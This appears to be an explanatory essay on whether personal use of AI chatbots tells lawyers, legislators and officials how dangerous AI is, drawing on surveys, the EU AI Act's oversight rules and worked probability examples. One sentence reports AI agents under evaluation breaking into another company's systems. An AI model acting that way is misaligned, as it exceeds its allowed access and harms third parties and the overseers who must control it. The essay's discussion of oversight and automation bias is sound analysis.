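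Court decisions show only that the problem hadn't disappeared. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors in a filing by a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to Vaquill AI. The court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology providers. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

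Whether a lawyer would have discovered a 17% hallucination rate through daily use depends on how she checked the answers. If she read every source and caught every error, she would have only about a 2% chance of getting 20 answers in a row without a hallucination, so she would know within weeks that the marketing was wrong.

Suppose instead that she only confirms that the cited cases exist. A tool that searches a real database should seldom invent a whole case, so this check might reveal one in 20 errors, and she would notice errors in less than 1% of answers. She would then have an 84% chance of noticing nothing wrong in 20 answers, and an 18% chance in 200. After a year of use, she could be convinced that the tool was reliable, even though about 34 of those 200 answers had contained a hallucination.

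## Inferring the dangers of AI at large from personal use

Someone who uses a chatbot for a year and notices little wrong may conclude more than that the chatbot is reliable. She may also decide that warnings about AI in general are exaggerated. When the managing partner asks how dangerous AI is at large, the solicitor's own use is the evidence she knows best, so she may well rely on it. Her reasoning would go roughly like this:

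1. I have used AI widely.
2. If AI were seriously dangerous, I would have seen signs of it by now, and I haven't.
3. The systems I use resemble the ones people worry about.
4. So the danger is small.

People often reason well from personal experience. A man who has eaten in the office canteen every day for a year without falling ill has good reason to think the kitchen is clean, because a dirty kitchen would probably have made him ill by now. The more likely a real danger would have been to cause trouble within the year, the more an uneventful year should reassure someone.

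Suppose the solicitor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and suppose that safe AI would never give her a sign of danger. If dangerous AI has a 90% chance of giving a user like her some sign within a year, a year without one should lower her estimate to about 2%. If that chance is only 5%, her estimate should fall only to about 19%. She can't work out from the uneventful year whether 90% or 5% is closer to the truth.

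### How wide one person's use is

The solicitor has used AI a lot by ordinary standards. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 31% of US chatbot users used one less often than several times a week.

But although the solicitor uses AI often, she uses only one chatbot, for a few kinds of legal work. Other people's use is narrow too. Among the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 86% searched for information with one, but only 20% sought emotional support and 8% companionship. A solicitor who asks for letters and summaries doesn't see how the same chatbot responds to a lonely person who talks to it every night.

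She could improve the premise by replacing "I" with "we". About half of US adults use chatbots, and if chatbots regularly did their users obvious harm, people would have heard about it. That argument is sound, but it depends on other people noticing and reporting harm rather than on her own use, so she has to find out what they reported.

### What ordinary use would reveal

Personal use is good evidence about faults that are common and appear in a chatbot's answers. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 US adults, nearly all of them chatbot users, on how likely chatbots were to produce various kinds of bad output. They gave offensive language, including threats and insults, an average rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The respondents' experience deserves weight here because regular users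 would know if chatbots often threatened people.

The researchers left malicious use and environmental and economic harms out of their questions because they considered these too abstract, large-scale or indirect for people to observe in their own conversations with a chatbot. A fraudster can use a properly working chatbot to write a convincing letter from a bank, but a solicitor who uses one to summarise witness statements won't see the harm to the victim. She also won't see how developers collected the training data, because they did so before she started using the chatbot. If AI puts translators out of work, her summaries will look the same. She is also unlikely to encounter a failure that happens once in a million uses, however severe it is.

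Malicious use depends partly on what AI can do, which users can see for themselves, but this doesn't help the solicitor's argument. If the chatbot can write a letter that persuades a reluctant debtor to pay, it can probably write one that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings. The solicitor has therefore seen a sign of danger and counted it as evidence that the chatbot is useful.

A user's claim that she would have noticed any danger is stronger if she has looked for it. *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked 254 US participants to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. A user who spends an afternoon trying to get such responses, and fails, has learned more about the chatbot's safety than one who spends the afternoon drafting letters, though she has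 still examined only its answers to her.

### What people think of when asked what could go wrong

As described earlier, participants in the survey by Li and colleagues readily mentioned faults in AI's output but rarely malicious use or developers' data collection. This suggests that people think first of the faults they can see. Each participant imagined a situation involving generative AI, usually a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one situation, the participant was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asked Waso for recipes. About half the participants read only the situation and had to name something that could go wrong. Of their answers, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% hallucination. Few described developers' failure to explain what their models can't do.

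The survey's design may be one reason so few people mentioned malicious use. Most of the situations cast the participant as Waso's user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. Participants had also chosen to answer a survey advertised as being about perceptions of generative AI, and 85% of them had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults at about that time. Only about 60 used no generative AI, too few for a firm comparison between users and non-users.

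Other answers suggest that people often believe in dangers they don't think to mention. The remaining participants read about a situation where something had already gone wrong, and rated how likely it was in real life. They tended to give higher ratings to failures that came from how people use AI. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays rated it very likely, while only one person gave that rating to Waso replying with gibberish.

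Participants also mentioned dangers that no chatbot answer would reveal. When explaining their opinions of AI's impact, 13% brought up job losses and 12% environmental damage. They had presumably heard about these from the news or other people. If the managing partner asks the solicitor to list the risks of AI, she will probably start with invented cases and may stop there. That doesn't mean she thinks fraud is unlikely.

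### From her chatbot to other systems

The solicitor's evidence comes from a legal chatbot, but the people who worry most about AI may have very different systems in mind. She can reply that developers often build several products on the same underlying model, so what she learns about one should partly apply to the others.

Inferring the dangers of other AI tools from personal use works better for faults a lawyer has seen than for faults she hasn't. If her chatbot invents cases, an agent built on the same model may well invent things too. But if her chatbot has never deleted a client's files, that is no evidence that the agent won't, because the chatbot never had access to them. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, whereas an agent may be able to send emails, run programs or spend money before anyone has read its work.

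She also hasn't used models that developers are still testing, and her impression of the public ones may be out of date. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had broken into another company's systems in July. Ordinary chatbot use would not reveal this kind of failure.

### Silly mistakes and astonishing successes

The solicitor could also use the same year of experience to support either of two cruder arguments. The chatbot has invented cases that any trainee could have found to be fake, so she might argue that something so silly can't be dangerous. Or she might argue that something clever enough to summarise a 90-page lease in a minute, as the chatbot has done, must be dangerous.

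The argument from silly mistakes has some force, because some of the most serious dangers would require an AI system to carry out a long plan without help. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 50-step plan only about 8% of the time.

However, a criminal may need only one success. If he can run the same plan 50 times, and each attempt is independent, he has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that can find and correct its own mistakes will succeed more often. Mistakes can also be dangerous in themselves, as when a patient takes the wrong dose of a drug because a chatbot recommended it. And because AI's abilities are uneven, a mistake about case law is weak evidence that a system will also fail at writing malicious software.

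The argument from astonishment also has some merit. Someone astonished by AI has learned that she used to underestimate it, so she should be less confident about what it can't do. A system's danger also depends partly on its abilities, since one that can't write working code is little help to someone who wants to write a virus.

A solicitor's astonishment at an AI's lease summary depends on what they expected as well as on what the AI did. A partner who last tried a chatbot three years ago may be amazed by the summary, while a colleague who sees such summaries every day finds it unremarkable, but the danger is the same for both of them. Besides the AI's capabilities, that danger depends on who can use the system, what it has permission to do, how well its safeguards work and how well its potential victims can protect themselves, none of which a solicitor can learn from a lease summary.

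### Whether users worry less

If people commonly reason from their own uneventful use, frequent users should see less danger than other people. Tolsdorf and colleagues did find that frequent users saw less risk, at least for the visible kinds they asked about. They used a statistical model to sort their 123 participants into three groups according to how they rated chatbots' risks, fairness and trustworthiness:

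| | People | Average rating for misinformation and unhelpful output (1 to 5) | Use chatbots more than once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hesitant Skeptics** | 37 | 3.8 | 41% |
| **Cautious Trusters** | 42 | 2.8 | 62% |
| **Confident Adopters** | 44 | 2.2 | 75% |

Use is far from a complete explanation, since about 15 of the 37 most sceptical people were frequent users. The survey also couldn't show which group was right. The Confident Adopters may have learned from experience that chatbots rarely misinformed people, as the correction hypothesis predicts, or chatbots may have often misinformed people without the Confident Adopters noticing.

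Knowledge about AI can go with the opposite view, as in *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT*, the research by Lee, Chung and colleagues mentioned earlier. Participants who had used the tool tended to recognise its benefits, but that does not mean they saw less danger. A solicitor may value her chatbot more every month while growing more worried about fraud.

Even a strong link between using AI and being calm about it wouldn't show that using AI calms people, because calm people may be more willing to use it. Suppose 500 people are worried about AI and 500 are not, and that 30% of the worried and 70% of the others start using it. Even if nobody changes their mind, a survey would find that 30% of users are worried, compared with 70% of non-users.

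Some evidence suggests that worry keeps people away from chatbots. When Pew Research Center asked US adults who don't use chatbots why not, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason and 45% said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. A lack of interest was more common, at 60%. But people may not know their real reasons, and some may have tried a chatbot once and given up after a bad answer, as in the hot stove effect.

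Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, examined UK surveys of 9,172 respondents from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society, and perceived risk to society was one of the strongest predictors of whether women used it. Stephany and Duszynski suggest that worry holds women back, and that this may be a reasonable response to real harms. But the two surveys had different respondents, so the researchers matched similar people across the years instead of tracking how each person's opinions and habits changed. The link between worry and lower use could therefore also arise because people who use AI less stay worried.

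A third factor, such as income, could affect both how much people use AI and how much they fear it. Confident Adopters were more likely than the other participants in Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey to have above-average incomes. Better-paid people may have more opportunities to use AI at work and less reason to fear what it will do to their lives.

### The same people before and after ChatGPT

Following the same people over time makes it easier to separate these explanations. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 5,899 Danes about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare in 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, and again in 2024. By then, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT:

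| | Later used ChatGPT | Did not use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits greater than risks, 2022** | 61.5% | 35.1% |
| **Benefits greater than risks, 2024** | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| **Risks greater than benefits, 2022** | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| **Risks greater than benefits, 2024** | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| **Don't know, 2022** | 18.9% | 42.7% |
| **Don't know, 2024** | 17.2% | 45.1% |

In 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks was 26.4 percentage points higher among ChatGPT users than among non-users. But the difference between the two groups had been exactly the same in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT. Someone who saw only the 2024 results might have concluded that using ChatGPT caused the difference. Both groups also became warier of AI over the two years.

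Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless found signs that using ChatGPT had changed people's opinions. They compared users and non-users who had given the same answer in 2022. Among people who had been unsure, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT came to think the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of those who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had 3.2 times the odds of making this change rather than remaining unsure (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4). People who already had an opinion were less likely to become unsure if they used ChatGPT.

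Regression to the mean could explain part of this. Some people who answer "don't know" one year would answer differently on another day, and they will tend to move towards the usual opinion of people like them. Most of the future ChatGPT users were already favourable in 2022, so an unsure person in that group was more likely than an unsure non-user to give a favourable answer next time, even without using ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but this would remove the problem only if those factors captured everything that made the groups different.

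Using AI may have made users more favourable towards it, but the study is better evidence that they were already more favourable beforehand. It is also a limited guide to professionals' views of AI at large. The participants were 65 on average, nearly half had diabetes, and only 13% of the ChatGPT users said they used it often. The survey asked about AI in healthcare, so it couldn't show whether people had changed their minds about fraud or autonomous agents.

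*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerted people to risks while they used AI chatbots. Participants judged individual responses more critically and thought them less likely to be correct, but their overall trust in AI chatbots showed no corresponding change. The study tested warnings rather than the effect of use itself, but it is a reason to doubt that users who get better at judging answers will automatically judge AI as a whole more accurately.

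To test the effect of use, researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for several months, then ask everyone about both visible faults and malicious use. If only the new users' opinions changed, the researchers could attribute the change to use. They would still need independent evidence about the dangers to know whether those opinions had become more accurate.

### Why rising use and rising concern don't settle it

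Chatbot use and concern about AI have both risen in the US, which might seem to show that use makes people more worried. The rise in use mentioned earlier, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, may understate the change, because Pew Research Center asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one and stopped, and in 2026 whether they ever do. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

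Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share jumped from 38% to 52%. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, while chatbot use has continued to grow. This timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that use causes worry.

Even if use and concern had risen together every year, the national figures couldn't show how use affects an individual. The invented percentages below show how many people might be more concerned than excited if use calmed them, and if it worried them:

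| | If use calms people | If use worries people |
|---|---|---|
| **Users, 2024 → 2026** | 40% → 44% | 60% → 58% |
| **Non-users, 2024 → 2026** | 56% → 60% | 47% → 46% |
| **All adults, 2024 → 2026** | 51% → 52% | 51% → 52% |

The bottom row matches Pew's real figures for those years in both columns. In the first column, using AI makes people less worried, but something else, such as bad news about AI, makes both users and non-users more worried. In the second, using AI makes people more worried, but concern falls slightly within each group.

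Comparing demographic groups doesn't show whether using AI makes people more or less worried about its effect on society, because the answer depends on which groups one compares. In Pew's February 2026 survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to use chatbots (66% versus 23%) and to expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years (48% versus 35%). But Asian adults were more likely than White adults to use chatbots (70% versus 46%) and less likely to expect a negative effect (24% versus 43%). Age and ethnicity are related to too many other differences for either comparison to isolate the effect of using AI.

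The figures for young adults suggest that many people don't judge AI at large by their own experience. Among chatbot users of all ages, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 9% said they hurt it. Young adults were the age group most likely to use chatbots, but also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Their pessimism may have come from the news rather than from careful thought about what their own use could reveal, so it doesn't prove that their judgement is better.

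## How overseers and policymakers can use their own experience

Members of the US Congress also get many of their fears about AI from other people. In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed many of them (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Days later, more than two dozen members and state governors said they had never or rarely used AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Although chatting with ChatGPT would not have shown them whether the warnings were true, some of their colleagues think they can't make good laws about AI without using it.

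### Chatbots in Congress

Some powerful members of Congress say they don't use AI. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when Otterbein and colleagues asked if he used it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in late 2025 that he didn't think he ever had. Senator John Hickenlooper uses it "for everything" and could hardly believe any senator didn't. Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

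In April 2026, Senator Angus King used Claude during a hearing to look up wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. Larreal (2026) reports in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* that King considers Claude very useful for data but is wary of its analysis.

Congressional staff are the heaviest users, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them. Staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort letters from constituents, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Many know that chatbots occasionally invent bills. Representative Cleo Fields's press secretary saves three or four hours a week with Claude, but Fields doesn't use AI himself, so he votes on it without first-hand experience of how it behaves.

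McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. Even a senator who uses AI at work every day may therefore know little about the systems a new law would cover.

Some legislators who use AI still worry about its risks. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, regularly uses language models to research and summarise bills. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she worries about colleagues "blindly asking ChatGPT for things" and about AI companies influencing the laws their models help to write. US Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information and has proposed stricter laws for technology companies.

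No study seems to have linked legislators' use of AI to their votes on it or their estimates of its risks. An anonymous Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that low use of AI had helped cause a "knee-jerk" negative reaction among several members. But members who already dislike AI may avoid it, and polls show voters turning against it. If Congress gave out access to a new tool by lottery, researchers could compare the members who got it with those who didn't. They would need to collect members' risk estimates as well as their votes, because a member may vote with the party regardless of how dangerous she thinks AI is.

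### The case for first-hand use

Laura Davis, who co-founded an AI startup, argues in the Washington Examiner that legislators need to use AI themselves if they are to recognise false claims about it (*Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?*, 2026). Her examples are a vendor who exaggerates what a product can do, a witness who misdescribes it, and an industry advocate who plays down its risks to kill a bill. Davis has a commercial interest in legislators using more AI, but parts of her argument are sound.

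Experience with AI is most useful for questioning claims about ordinary products. If a vendor says that its chatbot never invents legislation, a staffer who has seen another chatbot do so will know to ask how the vendor tested this. The same staffer will be less able to challenge an advocate who says that AI gives criminals little help, because using AI to draft speeches teaches almost nothing about its use in fraud.

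First-hand use can also help legislators see whether a rule is practical. Suppose a bill would require officials to check every AI summary against the original document. A legislator who has tried this with a 90-page report knows that it can take almost as long as writing the summary by hand, and that busy officials may skip it.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, says people don't need to take heroin to know that it should be regulated. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks legislators can't understand a danger without personal experience. They can learn about overdoses from death records and about AI fraud from its victims. But the comparison doesn't help with the practical details of a rule, such as how long a required check takes.

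Legislators who avoid AI may still gain some experience of it by accident. Senator Tim Kaine says he has read a lot about AI and doesn't need to use it to legislate. The only use he is familiar with is a tool that tries to summarise his email chains and often gets them wrong. If he judged AI by that tool, he would be overgeneralising from a worse sample than an afternoon with a current model would give him.

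### The case against relying on it

The most obvious danger is false confidence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that the speed and polish of chatbots' answers may "seduce" policymakers. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who questions ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, says it is like talking to an expert. He adds that users can't know whether its answers are completely correct, but knowing this doesn't tell him which ones are wrong. Coglianese suggests a better test, comparing the errors that trained people and a language model each find in the same draft bill. An office could do this with an old bill whose flaws are already known.

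Another objection is that officials may come to depend on the companies they regulate. An office that saves hours every week with a chatbot has a reason to oppose a rule that would make it slower or more expensive. The company also influences what the chatbot tells its users. The Washington Post reports that Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. Staff can see that restriction, but they might not notice if a chatbot described AI regulation slightly less favourably. Priestley asked a model for evidence of AI's risks and was surprised when it supplied some. Her test offers some reassurance about outright refusals, but it doesn't rule out subtler bias.

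Officials already regulate banks, phones and medicines that they use themselves, so dependence alone is a weak reason to avoid AI. They can reduce their dependence by using several companies' tools and getting advice from people who don't work for any of those companies. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild the in-house technology think tank it lost in 1995. The think tank could test systems that members never use and tell them how often it found problems.

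Officials' own tasks are a poor sample of what AI can do. Supervised access to more advanced tools would help, provided the vendor doesn't choose all the tasks, because it will pick ones its product does well. A committee would learn more by bringing its own tasks, including some it expects the system to fail or refuse.

### What the law asks of human overseers

The people who oversee AI inside hospitals, companies and public bodies have more specific duties than legislators do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these duties for "high-risk" systems, such as certain tools used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that provide such systems to enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, override their outputs and stop them. Companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely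 too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat the duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias as a requirement to print a warning. They also point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of that bias, such as workload. A hospital that gives a radiologist twice as many scans to review can undo whatever the provider's instructions achieved. Another article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

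The duty would also be hard to enforce, because an overseer who approves one wrong decision may have relied too much on the system, or may have considered the case carefully and still made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine overseers' working conditions and the times of their approvals. If an official approved 40 long files in ten minutes, for example, an expert could reasonably conclude that the official had not read them.

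Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that Article 14 may encourage providers to design systems that make overseers too suspicious, because it names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. An overseer who rejects a correct output could harm the person whose case it concerns.

For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires more than awareness. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches, and their errors are independent, both will miss only a quarter of them. But if both defer to the system, they may miss many of the same ones, so the second reviewer may catch few that the first missed.

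Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it. Duties for high-risk AI systems now start in 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit the article's requirements for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

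The same regulation weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. One reason legislators gave was the burden on smaller companies. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need to offer a standard course or obtain certificates. An organisation could therefore comply without checking whether its staff can recognise a wrong output.

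Military AI has a similar training rule, but it isn't legally binding. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asks states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use. Training should help them understand what a system can and can't do, judge when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause covers commanders as well as operators, which is sensible because a commander who approves a system may never see it fail. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023.

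### Whether training is enough

A warning is the easiest way to make people aware of automation bias, but letting students experience missed alarms worked far better in the Berlin experiments. That experience didn't help them reject wrong diagnoses, so training should include each kind of error an overseer is likely to meet.

Longer courses have not solved the problem either, as the trial with Pakistani doctors showed. Training can still be useful, but a regulator has no good reason to accept a certificate of attendance as proof that someone can oversee AI.

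The Bundesnetzagentur suggests courses on the basics of AI, its risks, the organisation's legal role and the technology the organisation uses. These subjects may help staff decide when to use AI. Its suggestions don't include practice at catching a tool's errors, but an organisation could add this to training for particular jobs. It would also produce a score for each person, which would be more informative than an attendance record.

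### Telling people when to check

Another approach is to give people better information when they decide whether to accept an output. The 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, mentioned earlier, tested two kinds of information together. Its registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, describes a plan to recruit doctors in Pakistan with at least ten hours of training on language models. Each would diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations would contain serious planted errors. One group would also see the AI's baseline accuracy and a colour showing how confident they should be in each recommendation.

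The accuracy figure helps a doctor estimate how often the AI fails, and the colours help her decide which recommendations to check. Because the same doctors received both aids, the trial cannot show which one caused any improvement. It also cannot show whether the aids would help doctors without AI training. Half the recommendations contained errors, so doctors had far more reason to be suspicious than they would with a tool that fails once in 100 cases.

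Confidence signals can also do harm if they are wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, people answered, saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was well calibrated in eight puzzles (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), the wrong way round in seven, and medium in five.

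| | Well-calibrated confidence | Miscalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain in accuracy after advice** | 20 points | 2 points |
| **Dropping a right answer for wrong advice (odds ratio)** | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| **Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (odds ratio)** | 0.54 | 6.29 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. When the AI gave right advice but expressed low confidence, people usually ignored it and kept their wrong answers. When it gave wrong advice, people abandoned right answers more often if it expressed high confidence rather than low, though even then most kept them.

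Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence was misplaced. A simpler explanation is that they trusted advice more when it was labelled as confident. Wrong advice always had a low-confidence label in the well-calibrated puzzles and a high-confidence label in the miscalibrated ones, so trusting the labels would be enough to produce this pattern. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people can tell whether a confidence signal is reliable by using it.

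The gain may be smaller in professional work. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help, so they had much more to gain from advice than a specialist would. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. The researchers did not account for participants' previous experience with AI, so the results can't show whether regular users interpret confidence labels better.

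An organisation can check a tool's confidence labels itself before giving them to staff. If the tool marks 200 outputs as high-confidence and a careful review finds that 30 are wrong, staff should know that "high" means about 85% correct. They can then decide whether that is accurate enough for the job. It may be enough for sorting letters but not for stopping someone's benefits.

### Combining 200 good results with a published rate

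An official's own experience is most useful when she combines it with other people's test results. In one invented example, an official oversees an agency that uses AI to summarise benefit claims. She has used the tool for 200 summaries and noticed no serious errors. An outside evaluator has tested the same tool on 5,000 claims and found serious errors in 50 summaries, a failure rate of 1%.

Her record does not contradict the published rate. By the formula used earlier, a tool that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of producing 200 good summaries in a row. If her claims are similar to those in the test, and she would have noticed every error, she can simply add the two sets of results together:

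combined failure rate = (published failures + her failures) ÷ (published cases + her cases)

This gives 50 ÷ 5,200, or 0.96%. If the agency produces 100,000 summaries a year, she should expect about 960 bad ones instead of 1,000. Two hundred good results should hardly change her estimate, even though they may feel like strong evidence that the evaluator was too pessimistic.

They should change it even less if she didn't check all 200. If she checked a random quarter of them and had an 80% chance of catching each error, her record is equivalent to only 40 fully observed uses, and the combined rate is 0.99%.

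She might reasonably doubt that the evaluator's claims resemble the agency's. One way to allow for this is to give the published test less weight, for example by treating it as 2 failures in 200 cases instead of 50 in 5,000:

| | She would have noticed every error | She would have noticed a fifth of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Published test at full weight** | 0.96% | 0.99% |
| **Published test counted as 200 cases** | 0.50% | 0.83% |

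The official should decide how much weight to give the test by comparing the claims in it with those her agency handles, and she should do this before she sees what conclusion that weight would lead to. Her own 200 claims may also be unrepresentative. If she used the tool only for short, simple claims, she should give her own record little weight compared with a test that included long, complicated ones.

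She could replace some of these guesses with facts by keeping a log. For each summary, she could record the type of claim, whether she checked it against the file, and what she found. She would then know whether she had checked 50 summaries or 20, and whether any of them were complicated. If she also chose which summaries to check at random, a run of good results wouldn't lead her to check less.

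The log still wouldn't show how many errors she missed. To measure that, a colleague could plant 20 errors of different kinds in copies of real summaries, mix the copies in with her usual work, and remove them before anyone used them. If she caught ten, her estimated chance of catching an error would be about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, instead of the 80% she had assumed. Her estimate of the tool's failure rate would barely change, but she should be much less confident in the agency's safeguards. If other reviewers checked every summary and were no better than she was at catching errors, they would miss about 500 of the agency's roughly 1,000 bad summaries a year.

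Both her record and the published test could go out of date when the developer changed the model. She could keep 100 old claims with summaries that experts had corrected, and run them through each new version. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, she would have a 96% chance of seeing two or more failures. If it rose only to 2%, the chance would be about 60%, so she would need more claims to detect smaller changes reliably. She should also try some claims that the old model couldn't handle, because the new version might handle them well.

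She could learn about the consequences of errors from other agencies' incident reports. A summary that left out a claimant's disability might count as one error in her tests, while a report might describe how the claimant lost her income for three months. She might also find errors that nobody had thought to test for, such as mixing up two claimants with the same name, and add them to her 100 claims and planted errors. But she couldn't calculate a failure rate from the reports, just as she couldn't from the database of court decisions.

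If a minister then asked her whether an AI agent should approve and pay claims without human review, her 200 summaries wouldn't help much, because they couldn't show how often the agent would pay the wrong person or whether a fraudster could trick it into paying.
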